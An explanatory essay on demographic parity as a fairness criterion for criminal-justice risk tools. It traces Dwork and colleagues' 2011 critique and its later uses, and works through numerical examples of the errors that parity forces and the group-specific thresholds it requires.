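# Demographic parity in risk classification: the critique of Dwork and colleagues and what followed from it

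## Risk classification and the demand for equal rates

Demographic parity, which many computer scientists call statistical parity, is a fairness criterion for procedures that sort people into classes. A procedure meets it by giving positive classifications to the same share of every group, for instance of men and women, or of black and white defendants. Its best-known critics, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), argued in *Fairness Through Awareness* that a procedure can meet the criterion and still treat individuals in plainly unfair ways. Later authors applied the argument to criminal justice, where a classification can deprive one person of liberty or endanger another.

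Criminal justice agencies have used statistics to estimate risk since the 1920s, beginning with parole decisions, according to *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017). The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Landscape* describes wide use in the United States before trial and in prisons, jails, parole and probation. An undated count, *Where Are PRAI Being Used* (PRAI stands for pretrial risk assessment instruments), lists 11 whole states and 178 counties in other states that rely on one of a few national tools.

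### From old cases to a decision

One of those national tools is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which judges use to help decide whether to release people awaiting trial. By December 2025 it was in use in 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts, according to *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*.

According to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), researchers developed the PSA by gathering 1.5 million old cases from about 300 jurisdictions and looking for the facts that best predicted whether a released defendant would miss a court date, commit a new crime, or commit a new violent crime. They kept nine factors, which are listed in APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the tool's public guide. These include the person's age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge is pending, and several entries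 from the person's record, such as prior convictions and earlier failures to appear. Each factor earns points according to how strongly it is associated with the outcome. Seven factors count towards the score for a new arrest of any kind, which is converted to a scale from 1 to 6. Five count towards the score for a new violent arrest, which is converted to a "violence flag" that is either present or absent. Local officials draw up a table that matches scores to conditions of release. The judge sees the result and can depart from it.

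COMPAS, a commercial tool often studied in research on fairness, works the same way but draws on more than 100 factors and gives scores from 1 to 10. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that defendants who score 7 reoffend at twice the rate of those who score 3.

In simplified form, such a tool has three parts, which Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) set out in common notation in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. The tool takes the facts *v* that officials know about a person at the time of the decision. It uses them to compute a risk score *s*, which estimates P(Y = 1 | V = v), the probability that someone with those facts will have the outcome Y, such as a new arrest. It then classifies the person as high risk if *s* is at least a threshold *c*, and as low risk otherwise. Judges can also set bail or order supervision, but most of the research reduces their choice to release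 or detention and treats "high risk" as meaning detention.

Choosing the threshold requires a judgement about harms, which data alone cannot supply. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, show that if a needless detention and a missed offender are equally bad, the best threshold is a probability of one half. The worse one thinks a needless detention is, the higher the threshold should be.

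### One table and the rates in it

Suppose a court scores 100 defendants, releases all of them as a test, and waits. Thirty have a new arrest and seventy do not. Setting the predictions against the outcomes gives a table with four inner cells:

| | Classified high risk | Classified low risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| No new arrest | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

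Most terms in the fairness debate refer to fractions from this table. The *base rate* is the share of the group that has the outcome, here 30 of 100, or 30 percent. The *positive rate* is the share that the tool flags as high risk, 40 of 100, or 40 percent. The *true positive rate* is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool flagged, 20 of 30, or 67 percent. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool flagged, 20 of 70, or 29 percent. If the court had acted on the scores, it would have jailed those 20 people needlessly. *Precision* is the share of flagged people who had a new arrest, 20 of 40, or 50 percent.

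A higher threshold would move people from the left column to the right, and both the true and the false positive rate would fall. The rates also fit together in an identity that holds for any such table:

positive rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

With the numbers above, 0.30 × 0.67 + 0.70 × 0.29 comes to 0.40. So the share of a group that a tool flags depends partly on how well the tool tells people apart and partly on how common the outcome is in that group.

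### The formula for demographic parity

For a risk tool and two groups A and B, demographic parity is the condition

P(classified high risk | group A) = P(classified high risk | group B)

where the upright bar means "given membership in". Tolan (2018), in *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making*, states it in this form for the prediction of reoffending, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues state it as an equal proportion of defendants detained in each racial group.

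The formula does not include outcomes. Let the table above describe group A, and let group B also have 100 members. Parity holds if the tool puts 40 of them in the left column. Suppose that only 5 of those 40 are rearrested, along with 5 of the other 60. Group B then has a base rate of 10 percent and a precision of 12.5 percent, a quarter of the precision in group A. Parity still holds, because the formula uses only the bottom row of each table.

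Demographic parity appears in practice in several equivalent forms. With two classes, equal shares of high risk imply equal shares of low risk. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, prove that parity is equivalent to proportional representation among the people selected. If women are a fifth of all defendants, for example, they must be a fifth of those classified high risk. Dwork and colleagues point out that, under parity, learning how someone was classified gives no information about that person's group. Working versions usually allow a small difference between the two rates or set a minimum ratio, as in the four-fifths rule of US discrimination law.

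The main rival criteria all use the inner cells of the table, or the scores behind them. *Calibration* requires that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. *Equalized odds* requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. *Predictive equality* requires only equal false positive rates. *Equal opportunity* requires that, among people who merit the favourable outcome, the same share of each group receive it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced the names equalized odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

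Even in a simple case, a tool can satisfy one of these criteria and still violate parity, and when base rates differ, several of the criteria conflict with each other. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, imagine a parole tool with a true positive rate of 60 percent and a false positive rate of 40 percent for both sexes, so it satisfies equalized odds. Half of the women and two thirds of the men fail on parole. The tool therefore flags 50 percent of the women and 53 percent of the men, which violates parity.

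### Why anyone would ask for equal rates

One attraction of demographic parity is that almost anyone can check it, because it doesn't depend on outcomes. A reporter with a list of decisions and the group of each defendant can compute two detention rates and compare them. Computing the false positive rate for detention requires knowing which detained defendants would have stayed out of trouble if released, and no list contains that. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that this makes gaps in decision rates more visible to the public than gaps in error rates. Parity also appeals to researchers because, as Barocas and colleagues remark, it is often the easiest criterion to handle mathematically.

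My hypothetical court released everyone, but real courts do not. People kept in jail cannot be arrested on release, so the data used to train a tool usually leave them out, and for some kinds of defendant there may be no released cases to learn from. The outcomes that do exist are arrests. If police are quicker to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, the records will make that group look more criminal than it is, a distortion known as label bias. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, go as far as saying that there are no reliable figures on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. An audit for equalized odds inherits any distortion in the arrest figures, while an audit for parity does not use them. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, give this as the reason parity has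 spread in practice, and cite an inquiry into whether Dutch students who received a government grant were eligible for it.

Someone who believes that the groups offend at the same rate, and that the whole recorded gap comes from policing, has an even stronger reason, because they would expect a tool without that distortion to produce roughly equal rates. Mitchell and colleagues list two further motives that do not depend on bad data. The first is that nearly every defendant would rather be released, whatever he or she would go on to do, so one can regard detention as a burden and ask how it is distributed across groups. The second is that one can accept the recorded difference in outcomes as accurate but hold that injustice produced it and that a court should not reproduce it in its decisions.

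Dwork and colleagues, like many others, regard withholding race or sex from a procedure as a failed way to stop it from discriminating, because other facts about a person carry the same information. They call the approach "fairness through blindness" and the overlap in information *redundant encoding*. In redlining, the classic American case, lenders refused service to whole neighbourhoods whose residents were mostly poor or not white, so they could discriminate by race using the address as a proxy. Dwork and colleagues also cite a study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends on Facebook, so deleting his own entry would have hidden very little.

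Many weak clues can together reveal which group a person belongs to. Barocas and colleagues point out that visits to one website may correlate only slightly with being female, but a browsing history contains many such correlations. If two groups of equal size differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of 100 independent, normally distributed traits, guessing a person's group from one trait succeeds about 54 percent of the time, while guessing from all 100 succeeds about 84 percent of the time. If using group membership improves a learning algorithm's accuracy, the algorithm will learn to combine the traits in this way without anyone instructing it to.

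Demographic parity avoids this problem by checking only outcomes. A procedure fails if its rates differ between groups, whether it used race, a postcode, or a combination of habits that nobody has noticed. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge this merit in the passage where they argue that the criterion is inadequate.

The argument from proxies is less clear-cut for risk tools. COMPAS does not take race as an input, yet an analysis of its use in Broward County, Florida, found that black defendants were substantially more likely than white defendants to be classed as high-risk. That gap could come from a disguised racial label, or from facts that predict reoffending and are more common in one group. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote, and dispute, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who stress prior arrests, which black defendants are more likely to have. But a gap explained by prior arrests could still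 be unjust, because, as Berk and colleagues note, a criminal record can carry forward earlier unjust treatment. A test for parity detects the gap in all of these cases but does not help distinguish between them.

### Two meanings of "positive"

The word "positive" has opposite senses in papers on bail and papers on credit. In a risk tool, a positive classification is the label "high risk", which usually leads to detention. Berk and colleagues explain that a positive is whatever outcome motivates the exercise, and that it need not be desirable. In Hardt and colleagues' paper, the positive outcome is the favourable one, such as repaying a loan, entering a college or winning a promotion. A false positive in the bail literature is thus a harmless person in jail, while in the credit literature it is a borrower who gets a loan and defaults. Barocas and colleagues call this reversal a frequent source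 of confusion.

Demographic parity imposes the same requirement whether the favourable or the unfavourable decision is treated as the positive outcome. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) makes this point for lending, where equal approval rates bring equal denial rates. Criteria based on error rates are more sensitive to this choice. In a bail hearing, the favourable decision is release, and the people who merit it are those who would not reoffend. Equal opportunity then requires equal release rates among those people, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues call predictive equality.

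### The charge against parity

Tolan traces the weakness of demographic parity to its lack of any link to the actual outcome, which also makes it easy to check. Suppose two groups differ in risk, and a court detains everyone above a single threshold. The riskier group will generally have the higher detention rate. To equalize the rates, the court has to detain more people from the safer group, release more from the riskier group, or both. The objection is that this can require the court to detain people who pose little risk or release people who pose a great deal. In the bluntest version, from Berk and colleagues, officials might incarcerate women who pose no risk to public safety so that the same proportions of men and women are released on probation. Berk and colleagues write that parity can lead to "highly undesirable decisions", and they cite Dwork and colleagues for the criticism.

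## Constructed cases: what Dwork and colleagues showed and what others added

Dwork and colleagues posted *Fairness Through Awareness* in November 2011 and presented it at a conference in 2012. They had online advertising in mind. A 2010 *Wall Street Journal* article had described how a tracking network sorted web users into 66 market segments, which Capital One used to decide which credit card to show each visitor. The danger was steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minority groups towards worse credit offers. Dwork and colleagues use three invented cases, each only a few sentences long, to argue that a rule of equal rates is not a sufficient safeguard, even though it would give minority visitors the same chance as others of seeing the better card.

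In every case, a protected group, which Dwork and colleagues call S, receives positive classifications at the same rate as everyone else. A positive classification means being chosen for a job, for an interview or to see an advertisement. The original cases have no numbers, so the figures below are only illustrations.

### Three bad choices at equal rates

In the case called "reduced utility", an organisation wants to recruit the most talented people. In the culture of S, the most talented students go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the rest of the population the reverse is true. The organisation knows only the majority's customs, so it recruits people who studied economics. Suppose each group has 100 students, 20 of whom study economics, and the organisation recruits all the economics students. It has selected 20 percent of each group, but it has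 the majority's best students and some of the weakest from S. The talented engineers in S miss out on jobs they would have won on merit, and the organisation goes without their work.

Nobody in this example intends harm. Dwork and colleagues attribute the mistake to ignoring membership in S, because the same degree indicates talent in one group and a lack of it in the other. The case therefore counts against "fairness through blindness" at least as much as against parity. It counts against parity because an auditor who compared the two selection rates would find nothing wrong.

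In the "self-fulfilling prophecy", someone deliberately picks unqualified members of S so that their failure will justify turning S away in future. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, 30 of them qualified, and an employer hires 10 from each. It hires 10 qualified people from the majority and 10 unqualified people from S. Both hiring rates are 10 percent. A year later, the majority's recruits have done well and those from S have failed, so the employer can cite this record against S. The employer has wronged the 30 qualified applicants from S by ruling them out, and will wrong any later applicant it judges by that record.

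An appendix to the paper describes a milder version in which a "less malicious vendor" picks members of S at random. About 3 of the 10 recruits from S would then be qualified. A qualified applicant from the majority would have a one in three chance of a job, compared with one in ten for an equally qualified applicant from S. The bad record would still build up, even though nobody planned it.

"Subset targeting" exploits the fact that equal rates for S as a whole do not imply equal rates for parts of S. An advertiser shows a product to the members of S who are likely to want it and to the outsiders who are very unlikely to, so the outsiders who would want it don't see the advertisement. Suppose 40 of the 100 people in each group see the advertisement, and 30 of the 40 in S click on it but only 2 of the 40 outsiders do. Exposure is equal at 40 percent, but 30 of the 32 people who clicked belong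 to S, so a click is strong evidence that a person belongs to S.

Dwork and colleagues return to this weakness near the end of the paper with a medical example. Suppose HIV-positive people are a protected group, and an advertiser would pay most to reach those who have developed AIDS. Parity limits how many HIV-positive people the advertiser can reach, but not which ones. The advertiser will drop those without AIDS, so people with AIDS will see the advertisement far more often than the general public.

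The same method can be used to exclude people. For example, the advertiser might have 10,000 potential customers, of whom 100 are HIV-positive, including 5 with AIDS. The advertiser puts all 5 into a category B, together with 5 percent of the HIV-negative people, which is 495. Category B now holds 5 percent of each group, so parity is satisfied. The advertiser then refuses to deal with anyone in B, which excludes everyone with AIDS but only 5 percent of the HIV-negative people. The advertiser loses so few HIV-negative customers only because few of the HIV-positive people in the example have AIDS. If half of them did, it would have to turn away half of its HIV-negative customers to exclude everyone with AIDS and still satisfy parity.

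The appendix, "Catalog of Evils", lists six practices that Dwork and colleagues want a fairness rule to prevent. Four of them exclude members of S directly or through a proxy: explicit discrimination, discrimination by redundant encoding, redlining, and cutting off any segment of the population in which S is over-represented. These normally lower the selection rate for S, so comparing rates has a good chance of revealing them. The fifth is the self-fulfilling prophecy. The sixth is "reverse tokenism", in which a bank that refuses loans to members of S also refuses one obviously better-qualified applicant from outside S, and then points to that applicant whenever someone from S complains. Dwork and colleagues list reverse tokenism as an abuse rather than a fault of parity, and their own rule, which requires similar treatment for similar people, is meant to prevent it.

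### How the critique reached the prison

None of these cases involves a defendant or a prisoner. The example of officials who jail harmless women comes from a May 2017 preprint by Berk and colleagues. They placed it directly after their citation of Dwork and colleagues, so a reader can easily mistake it for Dwork's.

The example is Berk and colleagues' own, and it differs from the three cases. The employer who set a trap for S could have hired 10 qualified people from each group and kept the rates equal. The recruiter who misread the customs of S could have taken 20 engineers. But if the women are safer than the men, Berk's officials cannot match the rates without making decisions they would otherwise avoid.

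In 2018, Tolan applied more of the 2011 material to criminal justice. In her version of the self-fulfilling prophecy, a decision-maker releases the same share of each group, but picks truly low-risk people from one and picks at random from the other. The second group then builds up a bad record after release. In her version of reverse tokenism, the decision-maker keeps some low-risk women in custody as tokens, to justify detaining men who pose the same risk. She blames parity for both problems, whereas the original catalogue did not count reverse tokenism against parity.

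Hardt and colleagues had widened the critique before either of them, in a 2016 paper. They credit Dwork and colleagues, whose paper Moritz Hardt also co-wrote, with having already argued that parity is "seriously flawed on two counts". One is that parity does not ensure fairness, because a decision-maker can accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other as long as the percentages match. This is the same kind of selection as in the self-fulfilling prophecy, but it does not require a motive.

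Hardt and colleagues' other objection is that parity "often cripples the utility" that a decision-maker could hope for. They imagine a lender with a perfect predictor, which approves exactly the people who will repay. If repayment is more common in one group, the predictor approves a larger share of that group, which violates parity. They add that such a predictor can hardly count as discriminatory, since it reflects what actually happens.

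None of the three cases illustrates the second count, although one is called "reduced utility". The organisation in that case loses talent because it misreads a culture, a mistake it could correct while keeping parity. The lender's loss comes from parity itself, and knowing more about its applicants would not help.

A later part of *Fairness Through Awareness* comes closer to Hardt's second count. It imagines a lender with two advertisements, one offering better terms than the other, and a population divided by credit score. With a population of 1,000, the numbers work out as follows:

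| | Lower scores | Higher scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of S | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Suppose the lender must treat people with similar scores alike, so that everyone in the lower band has chance *a* of seeing the better terms and everyone in the higher band has chance *b*. The share of S that sees them is then 0.9*a* + 0.1*b*, and the share of everyone else is 0.1*a* + 0.9*b*. Parity requires these shares to be equal, which happens only if *a* = *b*. The lender therefore has to ignore credit scores, for instance by showing everyone the better terms or by drawing lots. Dwork and colleagues call such solutions fair but point out that they don't account for what the lender wants.

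This result depends on requiring both parity and similar treatment of people with similar scores. Without the second requirement, the lender can satisfy parity and still use the scores. It could show the better terms to all 810 high scorers outside S, the 10 high scorers in S and 80 of the low scorers in S, which reaches 90 percent of each group. Those 80 people would then get an offer that 90 people outside S with the same scores do not.

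Dwork and colleagues still see a reason for the lender to consider parity. Without it, a lender hostile to S could replace the poorer offer with an insulting one, which would drive off nine tenths of S and only a tenth of everyone else. They propose a procedure for "fair affirmative action", which guarantees parity but relaxes the similarity requirement between the groups.

Later papers have often confused who said what. *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (2020) cites Dwork and colleagues for the statement that parity can "cause" a group to appear worse than others. In Dwork and colleagues' case, the employer causes this and parity only fails to prevent it. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) says that an employer who picks women at random is "intentionally" building a bad record, whereas the original catalogue lists random picking as the inadvertent version.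 *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) credits Dwork as well as Hardt with the point that an algorithm performs better for the group that dominates its training data, but Dwork's three cases do not involve training data.

### Permitting and forcing

Most of this confusion comes from conflating the claim that equal rates *permit* bad choices with the claim that they *force* them. The first is true if at least one way of equalizing the rates is bad, and the second if every way is. Dwork and colleagues' three cases establish the first claim, but Berk and colleagues' prison example needs the second.

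A court with perfect foresight knows that 10 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men would commit a violent crime if released. Without a parity requirement, it detains those 40 people and makes no mistakes. If it must detain the same number from each group, it can jail 20 harmless women to match the men, release 20 dangerous men to match the women, or detain 20 of each, which means jailing 10 harmless women and freeing 10 dangerous men. Each plan involves 20 mistakes, the fewest possible under parity. Berk and colleagues mention only the jailing of women, but they rightly say that officials "might" do it, since parity forces the court to make mistakes without determining which group they affect.

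The two claims also bear on different defences of parity. A single permitted abuse, however far-fetched, refutes the view that equal rates are enough to make a procedure fair. Permitted abuses do not refute the view that fairness requires equal rates along with other things, because someone who holds it can keep parity and add a rule against choosing badly within a group. Adding a rule cannot fix a forced mistake, because every procedure that satisfies parity contains it. Someone who holds the second view therefore has to accept the forced mistakes, or give up the requirement of equal rates where the mistakes are too serious.

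I think this makes Dwork and colleagues' conclusion both stronger and narrower than it is usually taken to be. They write that parity is "insufficient as a general notion of fairness", and their three short cases are enough to prove that. But the cases give no reason to think that a court with equal detention rates is doing anything wrong.

A constructed case cannot show how often a harm occurs or how large it is, and its result depends on what its author stipulates. Berk and colleagues stipulate that the women pose no risk, and Hardt and colleagues stipulate that the recorded outcome is the real one. The second assumption is fair for loan defaults, which a bank observes directly, but less safe for crime, where the record consists of arrests. A defender of parity who attributes the recorded gap between groups to policing can accept the arithmetic of the perfect-foresight court but deny that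 any real court resembles it.

### Would anyone choose so badly?

An obvious objection is that nobody would commit the permitted abuses. An employer who hires incompetent people to discredit a group has to pay their wages and rely on their work. Dwork and colleagues anticipate this, calling the self-fulfilling prophecy "senseless" and writing in their catalogue that the vendor is cutting off its nose to spite its face. They offer a more realistic variant in which auditors check that certain firms interview enough minority candidates, and the firms take less care to invite the best ones.

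Their source is a private communication from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, and they write only that this "apparently" happens, so it is weak evidence. But the example explains motive much better than the original case does. Interviewing an unsuitable candidate wastes an hour of a firm's time, while hiring one may waste years. If the auditor counts only interviews, a firm that doesn't care about the outcome will fill the quota in whatever way is easiest.

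A recent dispute in the United States closely resembles the example. The bank Wells Fargo required diverse slates of candidates for certain jobs, which paid more than $100,000 a year, according to Courthouse News' *$85 million settlement over Wells Fargo hiring practices inches toward approval*. In 2022, shareholders filed a lawsuit claiming that the bank had lied to them about its efforts to promote diversity. They alleged that managers met the requirement by interviewing people for jobs that were already filled, or people who were not qualified, as HR Dive reported. Wells Fargo agreed to pay $85 million, and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026.

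The bank said it believed the claims were "without merit", according to Black Information Network's *Wells Fargo To Pay $85M For Alleged Fake Interviews With Diverse Candidates* (2025), and the settlement leaves the facts untested. A rule about the slate of candidates for each job is also looser than one requiring equal interview rates. Still, a former executive, Joe Bruno, had called the practice "morally wrong", and other employees backed his account. Managers who had to report a number could have acted as alleged without wanting to discredit anyone.

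Hardt and colleagues offer a different answer that requires no bad faith. They point out that the pattern "can arise naturally" when a learning algorithm has little or no training data on one group. Suppose a firm has hired almost entirely from the majority. A model trained on its records can tell strong majority applicants from weak ones, but its scores for minority applicants are close to noise. If the firm takes the top tenth of each group, it selects well from the majority and more or less at random from the minority. The result is the same as with the careless vendor in the 2011 appendix, even though the firm followed its model faithfully.

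Tolan applies this to release decisions. If courts have released women more often than men, a tool has more women's outcomes to learn from and will predict better for women. The men released using it will then do worse, and this will continue as courts keep using the tool. The loop may weaken with time, though, because each man released adds to the records on men.

Software for reducing bias can scramble a ranking even when data are plentiful. In *Reranking individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) tested seven correction methods on five standard datasets. One dataset, used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, holds 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. An uncorrected model predicted high income for men more often than for women, by 26 percentage points. Learning Fair Representations, a method that rewrites each person's data to remove information about sex, cut the gap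 to half a point. But the model could then no longer distinguish high earners from other people of the same sex. Before the correction, a randomly chosen high-earning woman had an 81 percent chance of scoring above a randomly chosen woman who earned less. Afterwards her chance was 50 percent, the same as a coin toss, and the result for men was almost identical.

This result closely matches the case of the careless vendor, but two details weaken the comparison. The corrected model predicted a high income for only 0.5 percent of people, when 24 percent had one. With so few positive predictions, the gap between the sexes could hardly have been large. Goethals and colleagues also ran the method on its default settings. The damage came from the method, and parity did not require it. A much simpler correction, which keeps the original scores and sets a separate threshold for each sex, reached the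 same half-point gap, did not change the ranking within each sex and predicted a high income for 17 percent of people.

Favier and Calders (2024), in *Cherry on the Cake*, explain why it did not. They define cherry-picking as giving the favourable decision to one member of a group while refusing it to another with better prospects. Building on a proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, they show that a decision-maker who wants the best results under demographic parity never needs to cherry-pick, because one threshold for each group is enough and a threshold always selects those with better prospects first. Under some rival criteria, the best results may require cherry-picking. If a college must have equal precision for men and women, and its women students succeed more often, the remedy that least harms its results may be to admit a few women who will certainly drop out. *On the Societal Impact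 of Machine Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the best rule under equal precision can favour the "worst" members of one group.

The abuses that parity permits happen, or at least can, but each also requires spite, indifference, missing data or a poor method. A court with good scores and honest aims would have no reason to pick badly within a group. The objection that nobody would choose so perversely does not apply to the prison example, because the court with perfect foresight chose as well as anyone could and still made 20 mistakes.

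## When equal rates force decisions against risk

The court with perfect foresight made 20 mistakes however it equalized its detention rates. That number depends only on the sizes of the two groups and the gap between their base rates, and the same reasoning gives a minimum number of mistakes for any two groups.

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 defendants each, and 30 percent of A and 10 percent of B are dangerous. Any common detention rate between 10 and 30 percent then produces 200 mistakes. At 15 percent, for example, the court releases 150 dangerous people from A and jails 50 harmless people from B. The total is higher outside that range. At 40 percent, the court jails 100 harmless people from A and 300 from B.

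The general rule is a matter of bookkeeping. In any group, the number of harmless people in jail minus the number of dangerous people at large equals the number of detainees minus the number of dangerous people. The total number of mistakes cannot be smaller than that difference. For a group with *n* members, a base rate *p* and a detention rate *r*, the difference is *n* × |*r* − *p*|. Two groups with the same detention rate therefore give

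mistakes ≥ n<sub>A</sub> × |r − p<sub>A</sub>| + n<sub>B</sub> × |r − p<sub>B</sub>|

The right-hand side is smallest when *r* equals the base rate of the larger group, because then only the smaller group adds to it. So no procedure that satisfies parity can make fewer mistakes than

size of the smaller group × gap between the base rates

which in the example is 1,000 × 0.20, or 200.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the version of this result that does not depend on group sizes. Under parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the gap in base rates, so at least one group has an error rate of half the gap or more. They note that the overall error rate can still be small if the group with the large error is a minority. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*,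 restate the bound and add that the error may fall entirely on one group.

A court that wanted only to minimize its mistakes while equalizing detention rates would make all of them in the smaller group. With 800 men and 200 women, and base rates of 30 and 10 percent, raising the women's detention rate to match the men's means jailing 40 harmless women, while lowering the men's rate to match the women's means releasing 160 dangerous men. If women were the smaller group, such a court would therefore choose to jail harmless women, as in the example from Berk and colleagues. With these numbers, a court would prefer to release the men only if it considered a needless detention more than four times as bad as a missed offender.

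The bound applies to the total number of mistakes a procedure makes, including those it would make without parity. A procedure with perfect foresight would make no mistakes without parity, so parity causes all 200. Real tools often make more mistakes than the bound even without parity, and in those cases the bound can't be used to tell whether parity adds any.

### The same court with imperfect scores

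Suppose the court no longer knows who will reoffend but has accurate risk scores. Everyone has a risk of either 50 or 10 percent:

| | People at 50 percent risk | People at 10 percent risk | Expected reoffences if all are released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 600 | 260 |
| Group B | 100 | 900 | 140 |

With a single threshold of 30 percent, the court detains 400 people from A and 100 from B. It releases 1,500 people at 10 percent risk and can expect 150 of them to reoffend. Of the 500 detainees, 250 would not have reoffended. The total is already 400 mistakes, far more than the bound of 120.

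To equalize its rates with the same 500 places, the court has to detain 250 people from each group. In A it releases 150 people at 50 percent risk. In B it detains all 100 high-risk people and fills the other 150 places with people at 10 percent risk. The expected number of reoffences is 135 in A and 75 in B, or 210 in total. Each of the 150 swaps releases someone at 50 percent risk and detains someone at 10 percent risk, which adds 0.4 expected reoffences, or 60 overall. Because the number of places has not changed, the expected number of people jailed who would not have reoffended also rises by 60, from 250 to 310.

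Many people in this example share a score, so the court would have to draw lots among the 400 high-risk people in A and the 900 low-risk people in B. According to *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024), the best rule under a limit on the gap in rates sets a threshold for each group and randomizes the decision for people exactly on it. Here the thresholds are 50 percent in A and 10 percent in B, so someone from A with a 50 percent risk may go home while someone from B with a 10 percent risk stays in jail.

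### Why the best rule needs two thresholds

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in 2017 that a court under parity does best by setting a separate threshold for each group, so a cleverer rule would not have helped. Favier and Calders built on this proof.

They measure how good a rule is by what they call its *immediate utility*. Let Y be 1 for a defendant who would commit a violent crime if released, and 0 for anyone else. Let X stand for the facts the court knows about the defendant, and d(X) for the probability that the rule detains someone with those facts. The immediate utility of the rule *d* is

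u(d, c) = E[Y d(X)] − c E[d(X)]

where E means the average over all defendants. The first term represents the violent crime that detention prevents. The second is the share of defendants in detention, multiplied by *c*, the cost of detaining one person in units of crime prevented. If *c* is 0.3, detaining ten people is worthwhile if it prevents more than three violent crimes.

The court doesn't know Y, but it knows each defendant's risk *p*, the probability that Y is 1. Averaging over what it doesn't know turns the formula into

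u(d, c) = E[d(X) (p − c)]

Detaining someone thus adds *p* − *c* to the total, and releasing someone adds nothing. With *c* at 0.3, detaining a person at 50 percent risk adds 0.2, and detaining one at 10 percent risk subtracts 0.2. Without a parity requirement, the best rule is to detain everyone whose risk is at least *c* and nobody else. The threshold is the same for all groups because group membership affects the formula only through *p*.

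Suppose a court under parity decides to detain 25 percent of each group. The total burden of detention is then fixed, and the court can only choose whom to detain. It prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest quarter of each group, which means setting a separate risk threshold for each. If the court raises the rate, it reaches less risky people in both groups, so each increase prevents less crime than the last. The best rate is the point at which the crime prevented by detaining more people no longer outweighs the burden of detaining them.

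Ranking defendants only against members of their own group has the same effect. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe an earlier proposal to replace each risk score with a percentile, so that a black defendant who is riskier than 90 percent of black defendants gets the same score as a white defendant who is riskier than 90 percent of white defendants. Applying one threshold to the percentiles gives equal detention rates, but the threshold corresponds to a different level of risk in each group.

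The thresholds under parity lie on either side of *c*, and their average, weighted by group size, equals *c*, because otherwise the court could gain by detaining slightly more or fewer people from both groups. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact form for a classifier that treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Without parity, both groups would have a threshold of one half. Parity moves the two thresholds in opposite directions, by amounts inversely proportional to group size. If one group makes up a tenth of all defendants, its threshold moves nine times as far as the other's. According to *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022), the larger group should get the smaller shift because smaller shifts preserve more accuracy.

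As with perfect foresight, requiring equal rates distorts decisions more for the smaller group. The court will detain members whose risk is far below *c* if that group is the safer one, and release members whose risk is far above *c* if it is the riskier one.

### Equal averages, unequal rates

When two groups have the same base rate, the bound on mistakes is zero, and a court with perfect foresight can satisfy parity without making any. A court with ordinary scores may still have to make decisions that go against them. Suppose it knows little about the 1,000 members of group C and gives each of them a risk of 20 percent. It knows more about group D and can separate 500 members at 35 percent from 500 at 5 percent. Both groups have a base rate of 20 percent, yet a threshold of 30 percent detains half of D and nobody in C. To equalize detention rates, the court must release people at 35 percent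 risk, detain people at 20 percent risk, or both.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the same point with two simulated groups that have equal average risk, one of which has more members at the high end. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) explain where such differences come from in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. The average of a group's risk scores must equal its base rate, whatever facts the court uses. The better those facts predict the outcome, the further the scores spread from that average toward 0 and 1. A group can therefore have a higher detention rate simply because the facts predict outcomes better for its members.

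Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. The margin is the threshold, where a slightly lower risk would have changed the decision. A court holds two groups to the same standard if it uses the same threshold for both. A detention rate counts everyone above the threshold, including people nowhere near it, so it also depends on the share of each group that is high-risk. Neither equal nor unequal detention rates therefore show whether the court used the same threshold for both groups.

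The problem first came up in research on human decisions, such as police searches of vehicles. Nobody can observe the level of suspicion at which an officer decides to search, so researchers have to infer it from the results. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a decision algorithm removes this difficulty, since an auditor can look up its thresholds. That weakens one reason for using parity as a test, which is that it requires so little information. Knowing the threshold does not help if the scores are distorted, because the auditor still can't tell whether a score of 30 percent means the same risk in both groups.

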